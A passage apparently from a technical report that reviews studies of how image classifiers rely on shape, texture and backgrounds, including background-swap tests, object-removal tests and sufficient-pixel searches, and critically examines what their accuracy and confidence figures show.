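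Restricting the labels seems to affect the shape bias much less. In the detailed results from Kim and colleagues, ResNet-50's shape bias was 19% with all the labels and 22% with the restricted list. Averaging their results for 14 convolutional networks gives 17% and 19%. The paper's average match rates for the full list imply a close figure, 16%, but those for the restricted list imply 40%, even though only one of the 14 networks scored above 30% with that list. This casts doubt on the average match rates for the restricted list.

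Geirhos and colleagues noted that "a substantial fraction" of their images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise, and they plotted how often the answers matched either the shape or the texture. Later papers, however, often quote only the shape bias score.

### Testing shape and texture in separate images

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each class has 300 source photographs. For the shape classes, software cuts out the object, blurs its surface and draws its contours in white on black. For the texture classes, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object and rearranges them, which removes the outline.

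People found these images much clearer. They correctly identified 99% of the shapes (kappa 0.98) and 87% of the textures (kappa 0.80). Convolutional networks also did better on these images than on the conflict images. With all 1,000 classes available, their first choice was right for 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

The benchmark scores a network by how highly it ranks the correct class:

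sensitivity = [1/r(1) + … + 1/r(N)] / N

Here r(i) is the rank of the correct class for image i, and N is the number of images. An image scores 1 if the correct class is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, and 1/100 if it is hundredth. Kim and colleagues calculate this measure separately for shape and texture, to distinguish a network that is poor at both from one that is good at both.

The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, which suggests that it can use both. A network whose features each cover only 9 × 9 pixels scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture. This is good evidence that the new images separate the cues, since such a network cannot detect a long contour.

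However, these images do not put texture and shape in conflict. Equal scores mean that ResNet-50 recognises hourglass contours about as well as strawberry surfaces, not that it would weight them equally if they appeared together. The results also depend on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues used less distinctive classes, training methods designed to promote shape no longer produced a significant shape preference.

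The ranking also ignores confidence. A correct class in first place earns the same score at a probability of 5% as at 95%. The benchmark is a better measure of what networks recognise, but it can't show how confident they are when a misleading cue determines their answer.

### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* also avoids conflicts, but it starts with 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories. The researchers weakened one kind of information at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupted the object's overall shape, while a 6 × 6 grid also broke up its parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

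Twenty people and a range of networks classified the resulting images. People chose from written category names instead of icons, and they could answer "not clear". The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and networks kept. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network. ViT is a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of an image directly, and CLIP is a vision transformer trained to match images with captions.

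| System | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The researchers conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the contours of an object's parts, and that modern training reduces this reliance. The two versions of ResNet-50 support the conclusion about training well because they share an architecture.

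The researchers added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in the correct category and counted an answer as right only if the total exceeded 0.5. They also reported results for accepting the highest-scoring category, whatever its total. For the basic ResNet-50, the 0.5 threshold removed less than 1% of the right answers on the original photographs, but about a quarter after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Disrupting the object's parts therefore made the network less confident even in many answers that it still got right. The contrast may be larger than usual, because the researchers mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence.

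The conclusion about local shape is less secure because the researchers weakened shape more than texture. By their own measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture information. A larger loss of accuracy after the shuffle could therefore mean only that the shuffle removed more information.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* tries to correct for this. It describes every image with a fixed set of hand-designed features and measures how well they separate the 16 categories. It then compares blurring, which removes texture, with a smooth distortion, which disrupts shape, at levels that reduce this separation equally. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from the distortion, which suggests that they rely more on texture. This result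 is not decisive either, because the comparison depends on the chosen features and blurring also weakens the edges that define shape.

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, found almost the reverse of the shuffling result. They removed texture by repeatedly spreading colour along edges but not across them, and disrupted shape by filling 32 irregular cells with random pieces of the same image. A ResNet-101 correctly classified 33% of the images without texture and 85% of the shuffled ones. In the earlier test, the basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with less texture and 28% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. The networks and scoring differed, but such a large reversal shows that the result depends heavily on how each cue is removed.

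The same study gives the conflict images some support. Heinert and colleagues calculated a new shape bias score from the two accuracies, without using style transfer. Its ranking of 43 models was close to the original test's, with a rank correlation of 0.905. Style transfer is therefore unlikely to be the only reason some networks score higher than others. But 0.905 was the highest correlation from five ways of extracting texture, and a regular grid shuffle gave only 0.268. Accuracy on the images without texture, used alone, gave a higher correlation of 0.925, so the original shape bias may mostly reflect how well a network classifies images when ordinary texture is missing.

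### The case for conflict images

None of the replacements shows which cue a network follows when two cues disagree. The silhouettes and edge drawings that Geirhos and colleagues also tested contain no conflict, and networks may do badly on them simply because they look so unlike the training photographs. Style-transfer pictures are closer to photographs. The contour drawings in REFINED-BIAS show that networks can recognise some sketches, but Kim and colleagues selected classes whose sketches were likely to be recognised.

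The results for all 1,000 labels also support part of the original finding. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks chose the texture's class about five times as often as the shape's, and the restricted list cannot explain this difference. However, the cue the networks followed included colour and fragments of outline as well as texture, and it filled the whole picture. Much of this cue's advantage over shape probably came from the background, since ResNet-50 no longer strongly favoured texture once the background was white.

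The finding also applies to fewer images than a shape bias of 22% suggests, because most of the network's first choices on the full list matched neither the shape nor the texture. The cat with elephant skin is one of the minority of images where the network followed texture, so its 63.9% confidence there is weak evidence of how confident it was on the rest of the set.

Tartaglini and colleagues recorded similarity between images, which shows that the networks' preferred cue changed as the background faded, but not whether the networks became less confident before that change. Researchers could use the same faded backgrounds to measure confidence by recording the logits of the shape's class, the texture's class and the winning class at each step, using the full list of labels. They could also fade the texture behind the object while keeping its outline equally visible, so that only the misleading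 cue changed.

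## Pasting ImageNet objects onto other backgrounds

Style transfer changes both the object and its surroundings. The effect of backgrounds is easier to isolate, because researchers can replace them without changing the object's pixels. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with thousands of ImageNet photographs in *Noise or Signal*. They recorded predicted labels and accuracy, not probabilities, so their results show how often backgrounds mislead classifiers but not how confident the classifiers are when misled.

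### Building the test sets

Xiao and colleagues grouped 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They needed broad classes because too few photographs in each original class had a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the object. The resulting collection, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training and 450 test photographs per broad class.

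A rectangle around a bird also contains some sky or branches, so the researchers used an algorithm called GrabCut to find the bird's outline. They checked the test images by hand and discarded bad cutouts, including those that kept much of the old background. To produce a background without its object, they covered the object with copies of the largest strip of the photograph outside the rectangle. They avoided neural networks that fill in missing regions, because such a network might have learned that flowers often have insects on them and painted an insect back in.

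They combined these pieces into seven test sets besides the original photographs:

| Test set | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Mixed-Same | cut out and pasted | from a random photograph of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | cut out and pasted | from a random photograph of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | cut out and pasted | from a random photograph of the next class on the list |
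| Only-FG | cut out | black |
| No-FG | blacked out along its outline | unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | covered by a black rectangle | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | covered by copies of the background | unchanged |

The last three sets hide the object, and the next section covers how confident classifiers are about such images.

### The background gap

Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old background, which can cause errors even when the new background suits the object. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same, which has the same kinds of flaws, instead of with the untouched photographs. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand.

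Comparing two ResNet-50 networks shows how much this choice matters. One was trained on all of ImageNet, and the other on a larger set of photographs from the nine broad classes.

| Training | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| Nine broad classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

Both networks lose about 20 points between the original photographs and random backgrounds. The ImageNet network loses 13.9 of those points even when the new background comes from the right class, so most of its loss comes from the pasting or from losing details of the original scene. Most of the other network's loss comes from the background belonging to the wrong class.

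Across all the networks tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. The researchers could not fully explain the difference. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and using more photographs did not noticeably change it.

A network that handles pasted images badly in general could have a small gap simply because it benefits less from a suitable background. That could explain the ImageNet network's smaller gap, since the two ResNet-50s do almost equally well on random backgrounds but the ImageNet network does worse on Mixed-Same. Another test, however, supports the researchers' interpretation that the ImageNet network relies less on backgrounds. When shown only the background (Only-BG-T), it identified the class in 17.8% of images, compared with 43.6% for the other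 network.

Newer networks still have a gap. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports gaps of 4.7 points for a ResNet-152 and 4.6 for a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet with up-to-date methods. Two versions of DINOv2, which learns from a much larger collection of unlabeled images, had gaps of 6.0 and 5.3 points. The researchers' own network locates the object and then classifies only that part of the image, which reduced the gap to 2.4 points.

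### Worst-case backgrounds

A random background may contain little evidence for any class. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading backgrounds. They pasted objects onto many backgrounds and counted how often the network predicted the background's class. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background led to this error.

This figure is weak evidence about typical backgrounds, because each object can be paired with 3,600 backgrounds from the test photographs of the other eight classes. If each background independently had a 0.06% chance of fooling the network, nearly 90% of objects would still have at least one that did. The ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes was right about three times out of four when each object was placed on a single random background.

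One insect background made this network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. Most insect backgrounds fooled it far less often, but 66.55% of these objects were misclassified as insects on at least one insect background. In the additive model, a background that fools the network on half the objects carries stronger evidence than those objects do. The rate at which each background fools the network can therefore be used to rank backgrounds by the strength of their evidence.

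Worst-case backgrounds might work only because of quirks in one network or one photograph. Li (2026) tested this in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*. Li cut out objects from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects, and paired eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background. Li used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest pairing, then tested it on 20 others with new photographs. To control for the effect of pasting, Li also pasted each object back into its own photograph and excluded any test classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than eight out of 800. The remaining 14 averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one.

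The hardest pairing therefore misled classifiers that were not used to choose it. However, most of the drop came from a few combinations, especially airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. The sea appears in only 2% of COCO's truck photographs, but buildings appear in 37% of its airplane photographs, so a background can evidently be hard even when it is not unusual for the object.

### Sorting the photographs one by one

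Xiao and colleagues compared a network's answers to three versions of each photograph: the original, the same object on a random background, and the background alone. They did this to find out which photographs the network classifies with the help of the background, which average accuracy does not show.

| Category | Original photograph | Object on random background | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
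| Background required | right | wrong | right |
| Background and object required | right | wrong | wrong |
| Background fools | wrong | right | wrong |
| Background and object fool | wrong | right | right |
| Background irrelevant | same result as on random background | same result as on original | either |

For a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet-9 photographs, the two "required" categories together made up about 35% of the test set, while "background fools" made up only 3%.

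"Required" is too strong for some of that 35%. The network's accuracy fell from 86.0% on the original photographs to 73.8% on pasted images with a background from the right class, so the pasting itself probably moved some objects into these categories. The random background may have misled the network on others that it could have recognized without their own background, since its accuracy on plain black was 63.2%, about ten points higher than on random backgrounds.

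The 3% figure is for ordinary photographs, where the background usually suits the object, so it does not measure how well the network resists a misleading background. The network misclassified 14% of the original photographs, so misleading backgrounds may explain about a fifth of those errors.

### What the labels reveal about confidence

When a new background changes the classifier's prediction, the predicted label again doesn't show how confident the classifier was. With nine classes, the top class could have a probability of 12% or 99%.

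A background can also change confidence a lot without changing any answers. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one leads by 5 logits on a suitable background but by only 1 on a misleading one. Confidence falls from 99.3% to 73.1%, but the network is right both times. If this happened with every image, the background gap would be zero.

A gap in accuracy also does not show that the network is overconfident. If accuracy and average confidence both fall by six points on random backgrounds, the two are as close as before. If accuracy falls by six points but confidence stays the same, the network becomes six points more overconfident. The published accuracies are consistent with either case.

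Three recent studies come closer to measuring confidence. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models on about 954,000 images of ImageNet objects pasted onto backgrounds from increasingly unrelated classes. They measured how related two classes are by comparing the weights that ten trained classifiers use for them. For example, a background from a photograph of one bird is close to other birds and far from most household objects.

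Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant classes. The average fall was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after the researchers adjusted for the position and size of the objects and the difficulty of individual backgrounds and cutouts. But for 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise with distance. The overall decline also depended on the measure of distance, and it disappeared when the researchers used the classes' positions in WordNet.

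Under the additive model, the decline may come as much from the background giving less evidence for the pasted object as from a stronger conflict. A forest behind a bird is also evidence for other forest birds, so it helps the network recognise another forest bird pasted there, but not a television. The forest's evidence for the original bird need not grow as the pasted object becomes less related to it.

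Bersch and colleagues also examined the errors of one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which divides an image into small patches. When many patches of a misclassified image still pointed to the correct class, that class was among the model's top five 98.7% of the time, typically in second place. The figure was only 37% when few patches pointed to the correct class.

The researchers then tried a rule that replaced the network's answer with the runner-up when their logits were close and the patches supporting the runner-up lay near one another. On 75,000 images, the rule corrected 4,277 of the errors in which many patches had pointed to the object, and it changed 456 correct answers to wrong ones. The researchers chose its settings on the same images, so it might do worse on new ones. In thousands of the network's errors, the correct class was evidently a close second, unlike in the image of the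 cat with elephant skin, where every cat class was at least 5.5 logits behind.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use datasets including ImageNet-9 to measure how far the logit of the network's original answer falls when they remove a cue. This drop is a better measure of the cue's influence than a changed label, but it doesn't determine confidence, because the probabilities stay the same if every other logit falls by the same amount. Wang and Lu also keep only image pairs in which the logit falls by more than a set threshold, so their sample can't show how much a typical background matters.

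Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, print probabilities for two photographs. They gave CLIP a short list of possible answers and showed it each full photograph and a close crop of the object:

| Object | Close crop | Full photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | apple, 99% | tennis ball, 89% |
| Car | plug, 46% | car, 80% |

The apple is a clear example of a confident error in a misleading scene. The classifier was nearly certain of the right answer when shown the crop, but confidently gave a wrong one for the full photograph. Even allowing for rounding, the lead of "apple" over "tennis ball" must have fallen by more than 6 logits. The background may not account for the whole change, because the crop also made the apple larger. The researchers chose both photographs as illustrations, and the short lists of answers may have raised the percentages.

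Their method weights the classifier's confidence in each answer by how clearly a separate detector finds an object, then uses the crop or the full photograph, whichever scores higher. They report that this keeps most of the crop's advantage on unfamiliar backgrounds without losing accuracy on familiar ones. Confidence must therefore carry some information about which view to trust, even though 89% for a tennis ball is far too high. For the simpler choice between waterbirds and landbirds, *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) records how the margin changes when only the type of background changes, a test this report discusses later.

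### Why better classifiers are harder to mislead

More accurate classifiers tend to be better at recognising a class from its background alone, but a wrong background is less likely to mislead them. The least accurate ImageNet network that Xiao and colleagues tested identified 15.7% of images from the background alone, and the most accurate identified 20.6%. When objects were placed on random backgrounds, the same two networks identified 56.1% and 77.6% of them.

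Both abilities can improve together if the network learns more from objects than from backgrounds. In the additive model, suppose a weak network gets log-odds of 1 from the object and 1.5 from the background, while a strong network gets 4 and 2. When shown only the background, the strong network predicts the background's class with 88.1% confidence, compared with 81.8% for the weak one. When object and background conflict, the weak network predicts the background's class with 62.2% confidence, while the strong network predicts the object's class with 88.1% confidence.

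A classifier's accuracy only partly explains its background gap. EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 had almost the same ImageNet accuracy (77.2% and 77.6%), but their background gaps were 11.9 and 6.0 points. Among the classifiers that Li tested on new photographs, however, those with lower ImageNet accuracy tended to lose more on the hardest pairing (the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the loss was −0.80).

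Better accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the remaining errors are less confident. If the object's evidence is 4, the network errs only when the background's evidence exceeds 4. Such errors are rarer, but if the background's evidence reaches 7, the network is wrong with 95.3% confidence.

### Training on swapped backgrounds

If backgrounds mislead a network because they went with the labels in training, randomising them should help. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each version of ImageNet-9. The table gives its accuracy for four of them:

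| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 40.5% |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 14.6% |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 78.1% | 8.2% |

Training on random backgrounds eliminated the background gap. Accuracy on the original photographs fell by almost 13 points, but most of that drop came from training on pasted images. Mixed-Same training, which also used pasted images but kept the backgrounds informative, lowered accuracy by 11 points, and randomising the backgrounds lowered it by only 1.8 points more.

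Mixed-Next training shows why backgrounds from the wrong class must be chosen at random. The network always saw objects of one class on backgrounds from the next, so it learned to treat those backgrounds as evidence for the object's class. It did well only when the test images followed the same pattern. Given the background alone, it named the background's original class less often than the 11.1% expected by chance.

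*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reduces the work of outlining every object in a training set by hand. It trains a separate network to find the objects, using only a few hundred images in which people have marked the patches that contain the object (287 for Waterbirds). An image generator then fills the holes where the objects were cut out of their backgrounds. During classifier training, the method repeatedly pastes an object onto a background from a randomly chosen class, often after resizing, moving or rotating the object.

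Roder and Schweighofer tested background swapping on Waterbirds, with and without the rare mismatched birds in the training set. They measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. With the mismatched birds, standard training reached 74.9%, the best rival method reached 90.7%, and background swapping scored more than two points higher than that. Without them, standard training fell to 33.4%. The best rival in that test, which had exact outlines of every bird, reached 79.1%, and background swapping reached 92.2%.

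Many other methods depend on the few training images that show a bird against an unusual background for its type. Background swapping creates such images, so it works even if the training set has none. But Waterbirds is an unusually favourable test because its images were also made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so they resemble the method's training images. *ForAug* (2025) takes a similar approach for ImageNet, recombining extracted objects with filled-in backgrounds.

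Random backgrounds, like the random painting styles in Stylized-ImageNet, provide no evidence about the class, so the confidence of a network trained on them should depend only on the object. The accuracies are consistent with this but can't confirm it.

### When the background should count

Ignoring backgrounds entirely would also cause errors. A blurred white shape on an office desk is probably a keyboard, and people use the desk to recognise it. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested whether networks can use helpful backgrounds and still ignore misleading ones in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*. In one test, they pasted clear objects onto unrelated backgrounds. In the other, they blurred or otherwise degraded the objects but kept their usual backgrounds.

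Researchers trained 170 networks on each of two datasets, one with coloured backgrounds and one with photographs of scenes. Networks that did better on unrelated backgrounds usually did worse on degraded objects, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.88. Several training methods designed to make networks rely on the object improved performance on unrelated backgrounds but worsened it on degraded objects.

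In the additive model, a fixed weight on the background could serve both purposes. If two classes are equally common and the background matches the right one four times out of five, it should add about 1.39 to the log-odds of the class it matches. When a clear object provides log-odds of 4, the network classifies it correctly even on a misleading background, with 93.2% confidence. When the object is so blurred that it provides only 0.2, a matching background raises the probability of the right class from 55.0% to 83.0%.

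Ying and colleagues likewise argue that networks should rely much more on the object than on the background, but not ignore the background. They trained networks on a mix of ordinary images, objects on random backgrounds, and backgrounds alone. This approach outperformed strong existing methods on one of the two tests and matched them on the other.

How much weight a classifier should give the background also depends on where people use it. Janouskova and colleagues show a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa. Snow is good evidence for a snow leopard in a collection that includes photos from the mountains of Central Asia, but not in a South African reserve, where there are no snow leopards.

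## How confident classifiers are when the object is removed

When an object is pasted onto a conflicting background, both can influence the classifier's prediction. Researchers can measure the effect of a cue alone by removing the object and leaving only the cue. If the network still predicts the object's class with high confidence, it did not need the object to reach that confidence.

A network that is confident without the object may still use the object when it is present. In the additive model, a cue that adds 4 log-odds for class B gives B a probability of 98.2% in a picture without an object. If an object that adds 6 log-odds for class A then appears beside the cue, it outweighs the cue, and the classifier predicts A with 88.1% confidence. A classifier that ignored the object would still give B 98.2%, so researchers need both pictures to tell the two classifiers apart.

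The object may also be sufficient for the classification. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) reports that a single photograph often contains several minimal groups of regions, each of which keeps at least 90% of the original score when the rest is blurred. Finding such a group in the background therefore doesn't rule out another on the object. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) distinguishes a sufficient set of pixels, which preserves the classification when everything else is masked, from a complete set, which is both sufficient and necessary.

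Confidence is also harder to judge in a picture without the object, because softmax divides all the probability among the available classes even though none is correct. Suppose 90% of the water scenes in a training set contained waterbirds and the rest landbirds. If a new picture shows only water and we assume a bird is hidden in it, 90% is a sound confidence for "waterbird". But that figure is misleading for anyone who wants to know whether the picture contains a bird at all.

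### Whiting out the object

For the object-free versions of ImageNet-9, the published results are accuracies on nine broad classes. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, ran a similar test with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They began with the 50,000 validation photographs and dropped those in which the object filled less than 5% or more than 70% of the picture. In the remaining 31,801, they covered the object with a white patch. They tested 32 networks and tabulated seven:

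| Network | Accuracy on original photographs | Accuracy with object whited out |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.3% | 0.89% |
| MobileNet-v3 | 76.5% | 0.93% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.7% | 1.55% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 81.7% | 2.28% |
| EfficientNet-b1 | 83.6% | 3.78% |
| ResNeXt-50, semi-weakly supervised | 84.6% | 3.75% |
| ResNeXt-101-32x48d | 87.4% | 5.88% |

Even ResNet-18 named the missing object about nine times as often as random guessing, which would be right 0.1% of the time. Stronger networks generally did better, but the best of the seven still failed in 94% of the pictures.

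The paper's opening figure shows ResNet-18's confidence for a few pictures that it classified correctly with the object removed. These examples are very selective, since ResNet-18 was right on only about 283 of the 31,801 pictures. They show that the background can be enough for a correct answer, but not how often it leads to a confident one. For the full set, the study reports accuracy, which doesn't measure how confident the networks were in their many wrong answers.

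Some of the correct answers may come from visible parts of the object rather than the background, because ImageNet's annotations sometimes miss part of the object, such as a few of the ants in a picture of many. Sehwag and colleagues dealt with this by comparing networks with one another, assuming that faulty annotations affect them all. But a stronger network is probably better at spotting a leftover ant, so the rise from 0.89% to 5.88% may partly reflect better recognition of objects. The white patches could also have lowered accuracy by making the pictures unlike the training images. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) discusses this general problem with masking.

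How accurately a model can classify an image from its background alone depends heavily on the classes. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) tested CLIP on just the backgrounds of images from several datasets. On Hard ImageNet, whose classes have strong spurious cues, its accuracy was 81.3%, 5.2 points lower than with the full images. On a dataset of dogs, it fell from 50.5% to 5.1%, presumably because a garden or sofa doesn't distinguish one breed from another.

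As on ImageNet-9, the networks that were better at using the background also depended on it less. When Sehwag and colleagues kept the object and replaced the background with white or a texture, stronger networks lost less accuracy. Results were similar on *ImageNet-BG* (2025), a newer test that uses real replacement backgrounds. AlexNet lost 25.4 points of accuracy, ResNet-152 lost 14.2 and ConvNeXt-L lost 9.5, although a large vision transformer lost 18.0.

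### Deleting all but a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched each image for a small set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence above a chosen threshold when every other pixel is set to the dataset's average colour.

For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, the search masks one pixel at a time. At each step it tests every remaining pixel and masks the one whose removal lowers confidence in the predicted class least. The last pixels left form the sufficient set. This would take too long for ImageNet's larger photographs, so the search there uses gradients to estimate the effect of every pixel at once and masks many pixels per step.

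On CIFAR-10, the resulting sets contained less than 5% of the pixels on average and were enough for 99% confidence. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.14% for 90% confidence. When shown only 5% of each CIFAR-10 image's pixels, the three networks were on average more confident than on the full images, by 3.5, 1.6 and 1.2 percentage points. Accuracy barely changed, and a ResNet-20 scored 92.5% on both versions.

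Four people tried to classify 100 of these CIFAR-10 images, all of which a network had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. With 5% of the pixels visible, they were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people shown complete images.

High confidence is less surprising here because the search selects for it. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and there are more than 10⁸⁰ ways to keep 5% of them, so the search can find sets that suit the peculiarities of one network. One ResNet-18 classified its own 5% sets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18, trained in the same way from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy.

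Carter and colleagues nevertheless argue that the pixels carry a real signal. They trained new networks only on the 5% sets, and a ResNet-20 reached 92.5% accuracy on the corresponding test sets. Training also worked when a different type of network had selected the pixels. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4%, compared with 77.5% for the standard version.

This evidence is weaker than the accuracies suggest. The search uses the original network's response to the whole image to choose pixels, so the positions of the remaining pixels may reveal the class. A new network could learn to classify images from those positions even if the colours held little information. The researchers searched on the predicted class instead of the true one so that the search couldn't correct the original network's mistakes, but that network was already right more than 90% of the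 time. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* also points out that a network retrained on masked images is only a stand-in for the original.

When pixels are chosen at random, their positions can't reveal the class. Networks trained and tested on a random 5% of each image's pixels were right 50–54% of the time, so sparse pixels carry some information about the class, though much less than the selected sets seemed to.

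A real signal can still be a shortcut if it comes from something that merely appeared alongside the object. The ImageNet examples contain spurious cues of this kind. The pixels for "pizza" were mostly on the plate and table, those for "giant panda" included bamboo, and those for "traffic light" were in the sky. The CIFAR-10 case is less clear, because a few dozen scattered pixels may belong to the bird itself, and they aren't a spurious cue just because people can't recognise the bird from them.

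The location of the pixels also depends on the search method. Across ImageNet, the sets clustered near the borders of the photographs, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But the gradient search also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, where the one-pixel search had found different, equally sufficient sets. The clustering on ImageNet may therefore come partly from the search method.

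A different search for sufficient pixels finds them mostly on the object. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) covered regions of an image to rank their importance to the network's answer, then added pixels in that order until the original label returned. Earlier work with this method had found that the resulting sets almost always lay inside or overlapped the human-drawn outline of the object. Across 15 ImageNet networks, the average set covered 5–25% of the image. For Inception v3 it was about 24%, more than twice the figure from the gradient search, even though the original label only had to rank first, at any confidence. The size of a sufficient set evidently depends on the search as well as the network.

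The two studies also disagree about whether errors have smaller sufficient sets. Carter and colleagues found that misclassified CIFAR-10 images had smaller sets than correctly classified ones, which fits the idea that errors come from sparse, meaningless patterns. Kelly and colleagues found the reverse on ImageNet in all 15 networks. For one ConvNeXt, the sets averaged 12.2% of the image for errors and 7.5% for correct answers. Their method has no confidence threshold, and a wrong answer with a narrow lead may need many pixels to stay in first place. The link between small sets and confident errors is therefore unsettled.

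Newer work measures sufficiency and necessity separately. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) found that ResNet-50 and a small Swin transformer needed far fewer pixels than MobileNet for a sufficient set, meaning a set that is enough on its own to produce the same classification. Sufficient sets don't show which pixels are necessary, and necessity is closer to what people usually mean by reliance.

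### Photographs of the cue alone

Masks and scattered pixels produce unnatural images. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) instead used ordinary photographs that show the cue without the object, such as a hummingbird feeder with no hummingbird. They call a cue harmful if it alone is enough to make a classifier predict the class.

To find such cues, they split each class's logit into parts:

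logit(k) = c(1) + … + c(D) + constant

Each c is the contribution of one pattern in the network's last layer of features. The researchers identified the patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the main ways a class's training photographs differ. One pattern for "hummingbird" separated out photographs with feeders.

They then altered a plain grey image to increase each contribution and kept the ten patterns per class whose altered images got the highest confidence. A person looked at these images, at the training photographs in which each pattern was strongest, and at heatmaps of the regions involved. The person marked a pattern as spurious if these images and heatmaps consistently showed something other than the class's object. After a second person checked the choices, 322 harmful cues remained, in 230 of the 1,000 classes.

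Generating recognisable images requires an adversarially trained network, so the researchers used a ResNet-50 of that kind. That may have made cues easier to find, since *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (2022) reports that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to the background relative to the object. To confirm the cues in other networks, Neuhaus and colleagues searched a collection of nine million photographs for ones that showed the cue but not the object. They print ten of these for each of four classes, with confidences evidently from the adversarially trained network. The averages are calculated here from the printed values:

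| Class | Cue shown without the object | Average confidence, cue alone | Range, cue alone | Average confidence, five random training photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | bird feeder | 88% | 78–94% | 98% |
| Freight car | graffiti | 86% | 79–97% | 100% |
| Koala | eucalyptus or other plants | 58% | 36–74% | 96% |
| Fireboat | jet of water | 71% | 53–84% | 56% |

For three of the classes, confidence was higher on ordinary training photographs, as expected if the object adds evidence. The fireboat average is low because the network gave "fireboat" only 12% and 2% on two of the five training photographs. Two of the hummingbird pictures show bees on the feeder. "Bee" is an ImageNet class, so the network made a confident error about an object in the picture when it answered "hummingbird" with at least 78% confidence.

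The feeder is visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, but it appears in no other class, so it is strong evidence of a hummingbird when it does appear. A rare cue can produce high confidence if it hardly ever appears with other classes.

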